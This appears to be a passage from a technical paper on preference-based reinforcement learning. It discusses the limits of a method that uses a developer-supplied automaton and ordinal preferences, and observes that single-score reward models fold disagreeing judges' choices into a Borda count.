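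These results don't show how well the approach would work with human preferences. The developer has to supply the automaton, and the method assumes the agent sees the full physical state. The proof that the learned policy is nearly optimal also assumes the learned totals are close to the true ones, but the preferences only provide an order. If outcomes are random, the order isn't enough, because the best policy may depend on how much better one outcome is than another.

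Adding a stage or a longer memory to the model does not help when judges disagree because of differences between the judges themselves. Two people can read the same trajectory and prefer different endings, and a model that gives each trajectory a single score will still combine their choices by the Borda count.
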